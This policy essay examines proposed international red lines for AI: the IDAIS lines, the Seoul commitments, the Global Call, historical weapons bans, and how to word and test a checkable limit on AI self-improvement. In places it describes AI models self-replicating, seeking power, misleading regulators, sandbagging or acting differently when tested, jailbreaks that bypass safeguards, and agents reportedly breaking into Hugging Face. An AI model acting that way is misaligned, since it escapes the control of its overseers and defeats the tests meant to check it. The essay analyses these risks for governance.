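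None of these measures does much about election money. Congress could require groups like Leading the Future and Public First Action to reveal more about their donors, but it could not easily stop them from spending, because American courts have struck down many limits on political spending as violations of free speech.

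## The arguments for red lines and the objections to them

Industry pressure on a regulator is strongest when a valuable product is ready and needs only the regulator's approval. Supporters of red lines want to rule a few things out before that moment. The idea took its present form between 2023 and 2025.

### From Beijing to the Global Call

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, signed the resulting text, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five lines:

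- AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves, or to create new systems at least as capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
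- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The red line on deception protects the tests for the other red lines. The line on cyberattacks is worded so that a system crosses it if it is able to launch a serious attack on its own, even if it never launches one. The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

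Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, made a voluntary pledge. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each company chooses its own thresholds.

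The Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. They include Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and Jakub Pachocki, who later proposed OpenAI's "common limits". The signatories ask governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none of them, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

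### Harm that nobody can undo

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that penalties such as fines and lawsuits can't deter behaviour that leads to a permanent loss of human control, because no one could enforce them afterwards. At the Seoul summit, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, reached a similar conclusion from the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious enough danger justifies action before the evidence is complete.

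One objection is that a terrible outcome justifies a lot of caution, but not necessarily a flat ban. A regulator could instead assess each system and weigh the possible catastrophe very heavily.

Whether that works depends on how often the regulator makes mistakes. Suppose a fraction *d* of the systems that developers want to build are dangerous, and the regulator wrongly approves a dangerous one with probability *m*. It approves all the safe ones. A safe system brings a benefit *b*, and a dangerous one causes a loss *L*. A flat ban is better than case-by-case approval when the expected loss is greater than the expected benefit:

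*d* × *m* × *L* > (1 − *d*) × *b*

If 1% of systems are dangerous and the regulator misses one in ten of those, *L* must be more than 990 times *b*. If it misses half of them, *L* must be more than 198 times *b*. A flat ban is therefore justified only if the harm is enormous compared with the benefit and the regulator sometimes misses dangerous systems. A system permanently escaping human control could plausibly meet this test, but most other harms from AI would not.

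Delay can also do permanent damage. If a forbidden system would have found a cure for some disease, people will die waiting for it. Supporters of a ban can reply that a ban keeps more options open, as long as someone can lift it, because people could build the system later, once they know how to do it safely, while nobody can reverse an extinction.

### Starting with the worst outcomes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks rival governments could agree on at least some red lines because, he argues, every state wants AI to stay safe and under human control. His *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate forum, cites the agreements on nuclear safety and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as precedents. Chinese officials have made statements that support this view. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from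 China* (2026) quotes a call for the international community to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur".

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report that the same six areas came up independently in each of their workshops: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the report of its 2025 Athens Roundtable, also covers critical infrastructure and human rights. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, so their agreement is only modest evidence of what governments would accept.

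Governments can also easily agree not to do something that none of them wants to do. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither had an obvious reason to hand that decision to software. Surveillance is a harder case. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance in 2021, yet in early 2026 the US Department of War asked Anthropic to remove a restriction on mass domestic surveillance from their $200 million contract, and Anthropic refused.

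Unlike surveillance, loss of control would also harm the government responsible. The teams in the race model had the same reason to be careful, but they still took risks because each wanted to win. A shared fear of the worst outcome gets governments to negotiate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will give up anything valuable.

### A line that both sides can see

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. If two strangers have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place, many will choose Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point, and he applied the idea to war. Enemies can keep to a limit of "no gas" without negotiating, but to allow "some gas" they would have to agree on how much could be used and against whom.

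In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe never used gas on the battlefield, although they had large stocks. Britain and Germany also agreed in September 1939 to Franklin Roosevelt's request that the warring governments not bomb civilians. But a military target might be next to a town, or a factory might be inside one, and bombers often missed. Both sides loosened the limit step by step until they were bombing whole cities. This contrast between gas and bombing fits Schelling's theory, though other explanations are that both sides feared retaliation with gas and that gas was less useful to them than bombing.

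Critics object that frontier AI has few obvious places to draw a red line. Capabilities improve gradually, and no natural boundary separates a system that helps engineers write training code from one that designs its own successor. One frontier-company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected this change to be "much more gradual" than people assume.

People can set a boundary where no natural one exists. A speed limit of 50 works even though 49 would work just as well, and aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the accident risk they will tolerate. But drivers keep to 50 partly because the police fine them, whereas Schelling was explaining restraint between enemies with no police to enforce it. An arbitrary limit on AI capabilities would first need an agreement and some way to enforce it. A rule that no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon might hold without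 either.

### Exceptions that add up

A rule fixed in advance is also harder to weaken through repeated exceptions. Each exception may look harmless when someone asks for it, especially if the previous ones turned out well, and the person deciding may be facing a deadline or a rival. This kind of pressure raises *m*, the chance of approving a dangerous system in the calculation above. If *m* rises from 10% to 50%, the harm needed to justify a flat ban falls to a fifth of its previous level.

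The tendency of rules to harden is a drawback in an interim rule. With a red line, it is the purpose.

But how firmly a red line binds depends on the agreement that contains it. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach if they explain why, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A treaty is much harder to change, which is a disadvantage if it turns out to be wrong. One researcher told Field and colleagues that any capability threshold set now might look "pretty silly" later, because AI could reach it without much happening. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly summarizes the trade-off.

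A red line is best suited to cases where the reason for it will still hold after the next few models are released. The reason for keeping nuclear launch decisions with people doesn't depend on how much compute it takes to train a model. But a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute would go out of date as quickly as the compute thresholds have.

### Making the developer prove it

Russell would require developers to show regulators that their AI systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, under which a regulator has to show that a product is dangerous before taking it off the market. He accepts that "safe" is too vague a requirement. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports his solution, which is to write down some things a general-purpose system must never do, because nobody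 can easily write down everything that makes it safe.

In 2023 Russell suggested starting with proofs that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that did any of these things would have to be taken off the market immediately. This would apply to every copy of an open-source model, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

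*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* supports Russell's principle but says that, for many current systems based on large language models, developers "probably" cannot supply the required proof. Nobody understands the inside of these models well enough to predict what they will do. They also learn by imitating people, and people don't always behave safely. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

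Testing alone cannot fill the gap. Suppose a model fails a fraction *p* of the time, and a developer runs *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, it needs:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p* when *p* is small

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million tries takes about three million tests without a failure. Even that is not enough against attackers who search for the rare prompts that work rather than choosing prompts at random.

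A strict version of this rule would stop the release of today's leading models, the same problem that Janků's safety guarantees have. The essay accepts this. It argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need to be protected from, not on what developers can show, and that nuclear regulators demand very low failure rates whether or not an operator knows how to achieve them. This position is consistent, but its supporters are in effect arguing for a ban on releasing large language models, and they should defend it as one.

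Other versions are less strict, such as that of IDAIS, which would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations" as well as mathematical proofs. Drug regulation is also less strict than Russell's comparison suggests, since regulators approve drugs with known and sometimes fatal side effects when the benefits are large enough. A developer can fairly easily show that a weak model is unable to cross a red line, for example because it fails at every step of copying itself to another computer. But this kind of evidence becomes unavailable as models become capable enough to be dangerous.

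### Lines that miss the danger

Each red line needs a test, and the test may measure the wrong thing. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the risk it is meant to address. The AI Act's compute threshold is precise but has this problem.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), which Russell co-wrote, says that a good red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. It lists nine candidates but admits that some do not meet these criteria. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction counts as effective help depends on what the user already knows, and countries define defamation differently. Defamation, which was on Russell's own list in 2023, is also a harm that courts can deal with afterwards, so it belongs in ordinary law.

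The worst dangers are sometimes the hardest to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An AI agent that rented an extra server to finish a calculation for its user might meet that definition. The essay proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then working through cases to narrow the grey area between them. This may well work for self-copying, which involves actions that an inspector can identify. Power-seeking will probably stay vague for much longer, even with careful drafting.

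### Useful work behind the line

A ban on AI that improves itself could stop a lot of ordinary research, depending on its wording, because developers already use AI to write code for their next models. The Beijing line allows this if people explicitly approve and help. But if a manager can approve thousands of changes a day without reading them, the line allows almost everything.

Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, point out that American regulators often ban dangerous products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts in 1988 after they had killed a few people, and the Food and Drug Administration later banned powdered medical gloves. These examples show that governments can ban a product without waiting for many deaths. But children could play other games and doctors could wear other gloves, so people lost little from the bans. Someone who bans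 a frontier AI capability has to ask what else could provide the same benefits, and often there will be no answer yet.

### Loopholes and silence

If a government publishes a list of forbidden things, companies may treat everything else as permitted. A developer could advertise that its model crosses none of the five Beijing lines and draw attention away from harms not on the list.

The laws of war written at The Hague in 1899 include a passage, now called the Martens clause, which says that general principles of humanity still protect people in cases the written rules do not cover. Supporters of AI red lines have also said that their lists are incomplete. IDAIS calls its list "non-exhaustive", and Russell describes his requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Such statements help only if ordinary rules cover the rest. The EU's AI Act, for example, combines a short list of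 bans with duties for many other systems. A country that adopted red lines in place of ordinary regulation would have no such backup, and companies that dislike regulation have good reason to propose doing so.

### A call without a list

When the Global Call appeared, Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked it for leaving the actual red lines to governments, which it called "kinda the hard part". The criticism is serious, because a signatory who wants to ban autonomous weapons and one who wants to stop self-improving AI can sign the same text without either agreeing to the other's ban. Governments can likewise welcome the campaign without agreeing to any particular ban.

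The organisers see the call as a first step. A short text without disputed details is easier for former presidents and company scientists to sign, and the organisers think experts in each field should write the details. For example, in March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons published an early list of ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons.

The campaign against landmines, by contrast, made a specific demand that governments could accept or reject. From 1992, a coalition of charities called for a total ban on antipersonnel mines, and governments signed a treaty in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. One success doesn't prove that specific demands always work better, and a landmine is much easier to define than a dangerous AI system. Still, the Global Call has had more than a year and at least six workshops, and its deadline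 is weeks away. At this point, its vagueness is probably a bigger problem than losing a few signatories would be.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers about red lines for automated AI research. They had invited 182 people, and these were the ones who agreed. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

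Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response. Some thought that checking compliance would be extremely difficult, or that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was another problem, because a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

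Expectations about the technology clearly differed by affiliation. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The link between affiliation and views on red lines is less clear. The paper attributes reservations about red lines to two researchers at frontier companies, three former employees and both people from non-profits, but to no academics. That doesn't mean academics supported red lines, since they may have thought less about the question. One doctoral student said that most AI researchers never consider the problem.

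Almost all participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their own research. One reason is that outsiders may not see much of this work. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep for internal use any models that can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. But just five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. The others' support for transparency is compatible with having both, and a government could hardly enforce a red line on internal models without such reports.

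The sample is small and not random. Only about one in seven people invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through the interviewers' contacts or other participants' recommendations. One person developed the categories for the answers, with no second coder to check them, and Anthropic's model Claude helped sort the participants' positions. The interviews took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds. The study is useful for its arguments, but it cannot show what share of AI researchers support red lines.

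### Bans on weapons and cloning

The Global Call cites earlier bans as evidence that countries can agree on red lines. Their record is mixed.

| Ban | What it forbids | International inspections | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972 convention) | Developing, making and keeping them | None | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons (1993 convention) | The same, and using them | Yes | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria used gas after joining |
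| Blinding laser weapons (1995 protocol) | Using them and transferring them | None | No confirmed use in war |
| Human reproductive cloning (2005 UN declaration and national laws) | Cloning a human being | None | No confirmed birth |

The ban on blinding lasers came before any army had used them widely. It helped that the weapon was horrifying but not very important, since soldiers had many other ways to fight. The ban is also narrow. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. A ban on all military lasers would have been much harder to agree on.

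The failed attempt at a treaty on human cloning shows what can happen when a proposal is too broad. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, almost every government wanted to prevent the birth of a cloned human. But at the United Nations, some countries also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and others refused. The treaty talks failed, and the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34. The norm against cloned babies has held anyway, through national laws and the opposition of most scientists. It has also helped that cloning is unreliable in animals, that few people want it, and that nobody becomes rich or powerful by being the first to break the rule.

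The chemical weapons ban is the best example of a prohibition with real checks. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the weapons' use in war but let countries keep them, and Iraq, which had joined, used gas against Iran in the 1980s. The 1993 convention banned possession too and created an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. But Syria, which joined in 2013, secretly kept some of its weapons and used gas again. Inspectors can confirm that a government has destroyed the weapons it declared, but hidden ones are much harder to find.

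The convention on biological weapons had no inspectorate. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, partly because it thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and signed it in 1972. It then expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people to work on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

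Ken Alibek, one of the programme's managers, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991 and found no sign of it. The ban had no inspections to correct that belief, and Soviet scientists kept competing with a weapons programme the Americans had ended.

A secret AI project would be hard to detect, because a data centre that trains a forbidden system looks much like any other, just as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Even if the United States was wrong about Soviet biological weapons, its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. But a country that kept to a red line on AI while a rival secretly crossed it might have no comparable protection.

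## How to write a red line that can be checked

The Biological Weapons Convention would be hard to enforce even if it had inspectors. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector who found a vat of anthrax would still have to work out what it was for. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals and limits how much of the most dangerous ones a country may hold, which an inspector can check by weighing them. Most proposed red lines for AI are worded more like the biological convention.

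The IDAIS line on self-improvement is a good one to practise on, because developers already do a mild version of what it forbids. IDAIS worded it to rule out systems that are "able to" copy or improve themselves, or to create others of similar or greater abilities, unless people explicitly approve and help. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one still. In September 2026, three civil society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit this process.

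### What a good line looks like

The World Economic Forum article defines its three criteria. Clarity means that people can define and measure the forbidden behaviour. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation does severe harm and that most societies would condemn it. Universality means that the line is the same in every context, country and period. The article also says that compliance should take real engineering, not just filtering a model's outputs.

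Self-replication meets these criteria fairly well, but self-improvement doesn't, because people disagree about what it is and companies advertise the mild version as progress. The World Economic Forum's nine candidate red lines include a ban on self-replication but none on self-improvement.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. The highest-rated statement, averaging 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. Support for expressing thresholds in numbers was much weaker, averaging 0.62.

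Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good idea, so it is better evidence about how to design them than about whether to have them.

### Choose what the line binds

Whether a red line applies to a use, a system or a developer affects when it can be enforced. The World Economic Forum expects governments to enforce lines on use mainly by punishing violations afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. Lines on a system's behaviour may need to be enforced through design requirements before release. If an AI agent spies on someone through a webcam to carry out a legitimate request, punishing the user would make no sense, because the user did nothing wrong.

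IDAIS chose to apply its red line to the AI system, but "able to" can mean two things. If it means what a model could do if someone gave it computers and removed its restrictions, a model with that ability crosses the line even while stored unused on a disk. If it means what the model can do in its current setting, a very capable model complies as long as it is secured well enough.

Under the stricter meaning, which Schuett and colleagues use, red lines are capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. This definition covers theft, since a thief would remove the safeguards. But it requires testers to find the limits of what a model can do, and they often can't. The looser meaning is easier to check, but the answer changes whenever someone moves the model or gives it new tools.

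Binding the developer avoids much of this difficulty. Companies keep records of what they train and who approved it, and a government can fine a company but not a model. But a red line for developers does nothing about a stolen or escaped model. For self-improvement, it is probably best to put the prohibition on the developer and use the model's capability as an early warning.

### Define the forbidden act

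If the ban on copying is read literally, companies breach it every day. A popular model runs as thousands of identical copies, and some AI agents start copies of themselves to share a task. Few people find this alarming, because the copies stay on computers the company controls. A usable definition would forbid an AI system from running copies of itself anywhere its developer or authorised user can't shut them down.

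"Improve itself" is harder to define. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. If a model writes itself better notes for its next task, the product improves but the model's files stay the same. If it writes the code that trains its successor, it improves a different model. The IDAIS wording covers successors with similar or greater abilities, but it allows a model to train weaker ones.

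The amount of human approval matters most. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. It also says that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. (The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* repeats the 80% and 26% figures without naming the company.) METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that people remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These facts give very different results for different wordings:

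| Wording | Result on the facts of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI system may help to improve AI systems | Already breached, by every leading developer |
| No AI system may lead more than 10% of a developer's AI research | Already breached by Anthropic, on its own figures |
| No AI system may improve itself without any human involvement | Almost impossible to breach, since someone always supplies the computers |
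| No AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Unclear, because nobody has said how much approval is enough |
| No developer may start a large training run until a named person has examined and approved its design | Testable from the company's records |

The 10% wording is only as precise as the definition of "lead". Anthropic wrote that definition and used its own models to rate the work. A slightly stricter definition could lower the figure to 9% even if the company's work stayed the same.

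A red line that companies have already crossed can still be useful, since a government could order them to go back behind it. But the government would have to stop work already under way at companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If it set the line and didn't enforce it, developers would take its next one less seriously.

The last wording also has a weakness. Thomas Cao, a professor at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check an AI agent's work in time. A reviewer who approves 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Cao would measure human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.

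An inspector could test this by planting flaws among the changes that reviewers see. Suppose the inspector plants 20 and sets a pass mark of 16. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of flaws would pass about 96% of the time, while one who catches only half would pass less than 1% of the time. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, which will get harder as AI systems write more complicated code, but checking whether a person is paying attention is still much easier than finding out everything a model can do.

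### Pick something an outsider can observe

The tester needs something to measure. Training compute is the easiest to count, but 25 of the 45 people in the public consultation called it an imperfect measure of risk. The experts in the survey broadly agreed (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a system is unacceptable.

Capability evaluations measure something closer to the danger. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that most existing thresholds are defined in words such as "meaningful uplift", which two testers could apply differently. They also held a workshop where 22 experts raised several problems with benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Models reach the top score, and the test can then no longer distinguish between them. Developers train models for the test, and some models behave differently when they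 detect that they are being tested.

The testing set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. If a red line were set at 80%, the same model would cross it only with the second set-up.

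A drafter therefore has to specify the tools, time, number of attempts and budget for the test. A common set-up allows fairer comparisons between companies, but a ban should use the strongest set-up available, because people who want to use a dangerous capability will not limit themselves to the standard software. A sensible rule would require testing with both and count the higher score.

The tester also has to see the company's unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate of the company's rate of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times its earlier rate.

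The best indicator for the self-improvement line is the signed approvals for training runs, checked against the logs of the computers that did the training, together with the results of the planted-flaw tests. A company could falsify these records, but several employees would have to take part. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues feared that a concrete line can stop matching the risk. That might happen here, because people could examine and approve every step of a very dangerous project.

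### Work out how often the test will be wrong

Suppose 5 of every 100 new models have a forbidden capability. A test catches 80% of them and also gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless models. It will flag 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones on average, so only 4 of the 13.5 alarms are real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = *ds* / (*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

Here *d* is the fraction of models that are dangerous, *s* is the fraction of dangerous models that the test catches, and *f* is the fraction of harmless models that it wrongly flags.

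The test gets worse if models hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If that cuts the catch rate to 40%, the test misses 3 of the 5 dangerous models. A second test can help, but how much depends on how the drafter combines the results:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous models flagged (of 5) | Harmless models flagged (of 95) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
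| One test | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| One test, and models hide their ability | 2 | 9.5 | 17% |
| Two tests, and both must be positive | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Two tests, and either may be positive | 4.8 | 18.05 | 21% |

Requiring both tests to be positive, rather than either one, flags fewer harmless models but misses more of the dangerous ones. One positive test is enough for an early-warning line, where an alarm only leads to a closer look. A ban needs stronger evidence, or developers will spend much of their time disputing false alarms. The last two rows assume that the tests fail independently, but a model that hides its ability on one will probably hide it on the other.

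Even a good measurement can leave it unclear whether a company has crossed a line. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. If a red line were set at twice the earlier rate, Anthropic would be just under it on the central estimate and well over it at the top of the interval. The rule must therefore specify whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts.

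Since IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, the top of the interval is the natural choice. It gives developers a reason to pay for more precise tests, because an imprecise result counts against them. But a small developer with little data could then cross the line without doing anything unusual.

### How three companies word theirs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's took effect in July 2026, and Cotra (2026) paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The other two are from 2025.

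| Company | When a model or company reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is, or will foreseeably be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A model is a superhuman research agent, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |
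| Google DeepMind | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates; a separate level covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |

A company that tripled its rate of progress would probably cross Anthropic's threshold but not the speed test in OpenAI's. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means. None of the three mentions human approval, which is central to the IDAIS line. They measure how fast or how capable the process is, so a company could cross all of them or none, whether or not people approved the work.

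OpenAI's speed test also comes late, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. If a company had to progress at five times the 2024 rate for four months before the test counted, it would by then have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI's other test, the superhuman research agent, is meant to come earlier, but it has no numerical threshold. Anthropic's threshold also covers a speed-up that the company expects, which could give it more time.

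Companies write these thresholds themselves, so they can move them. Anthropic's 2025 policy compared a year's progress with the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic measured progress in "effective" training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, and estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year. Fitting two years of progress into one would therefore mean growth of about 1,225-fold (35²), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The 2026 version compares progress with the fastest sustained rate instead of the average.

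That change can determine whether a company crosses the threshold. Suppose the fastest sustained rate was 1.5 times the average. Doubling it would require three times the average, so a company at 2.5 times the average would cross the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since effective compute is hard to calculate and a recent rate may be a fairer comparison. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a new measure is more accurate or just more convenient for the company. A law could require a company that changes its measure to report both the old and new figures for a year, and could keep the old threshold in force during that year.

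### Set an early-warning line

An early-warning line has to be far enough below the red line to leave time to act, and how far depends on how fast the indicator moves. For example, the share of research that Claude leads went from about 1% in February to 26% in August. With a hypothetical red line at 50%, the share would reach it in a little under six months if it kept rising by the same number of points each month, or in about five weeks if it kept multiplying by the same factor each month.

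A regulator that needs three months to respond would therefore want its warning at about 37% in the first case and 10% in the second. August's figure was 26%, so a cautious regulator would already have needed its warning, while one that assumed steady growth would think it had plenty of time. Much of the decision depends on which growth assumption drafters choose, so they should state it openly.

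Nuclear regulation in the United States also has two levels. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators must show that the yearly risk of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 and that of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. Core damage usually comes before a release, so limiting core damage helps prevent releases. Engineers can estimate these risks because they know how a reactor's parts fail, but nobody can yet make such estimates for an AI system.

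An early-warning line can rest on weaker evidence than a ban. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, proposes measuring which values a model ranks highest, such as whether it ranks power above fairness. A model that meets one of two criteria gets a "watch" label, and one that meets both counts as a confirmed risk. Lee set the limits using only seven models and acknowledges that the link between these rankings and models' behavior still needs testing. This evidence might justify a closer look at a model, but it is far too weak to justify a ban.

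Anthropic already has an early-warning threshold for automated research, and its experience shows how such a line can fail. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The review came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, it would have made about seven months' worth of progress at the earlier pace in that time.

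Whether Anthropic has crossed the main threshold is now in dispute as well. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks it already has.

### Name who tests, and when

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed strongly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds. They rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and also opposed letting governments alone do so (−0.42). They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and civil society (1.08). For testing, they favoured accredited outsiders (1.28) over government bodies (0.89) and companies (0.79).

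Private-sector respondents averaged 0.5 when asked whether a company that exceeds a capability threshold should tell an independent public body, while all other respondents averaged 1.33.

Roles are clearer in other dangerous industries. As Behrens and Özcan describe, a nuclear regulator decides what risk is acceptable, the operator has to prove that its plant meets the limit, and the regulator inspects. AI companies have mostly done all three themselves. Leaving them only the job of proving that they meet the limit would be a large improvement, although a regulator would first need staff who understand the evidence.

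METR's work at Anthropic is probably the best example so far of a deep outside assessment. Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers, but it had the right to remove confidential information from the published text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

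Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026), he says that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. This fear is reasonable, but it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors. A red line could require the tester to give the full report to a regulator that must keep it secret, and to publish a shorter version.

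Salvaggio raises a different conflict of interest. Anthropic commissioned the assessment, which came out when the company was about to sell shares to the public. A company looking for investors may be happy for them to hear that its models are improving twice as fast as before. A tester who depends on the company could therefore be under pressure to exaggerate the models' progress, as well as to play down their danger, which is the usual worry.

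In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which suggests that an unfavourable review need not end a developer's relationship with an outside reviewer.

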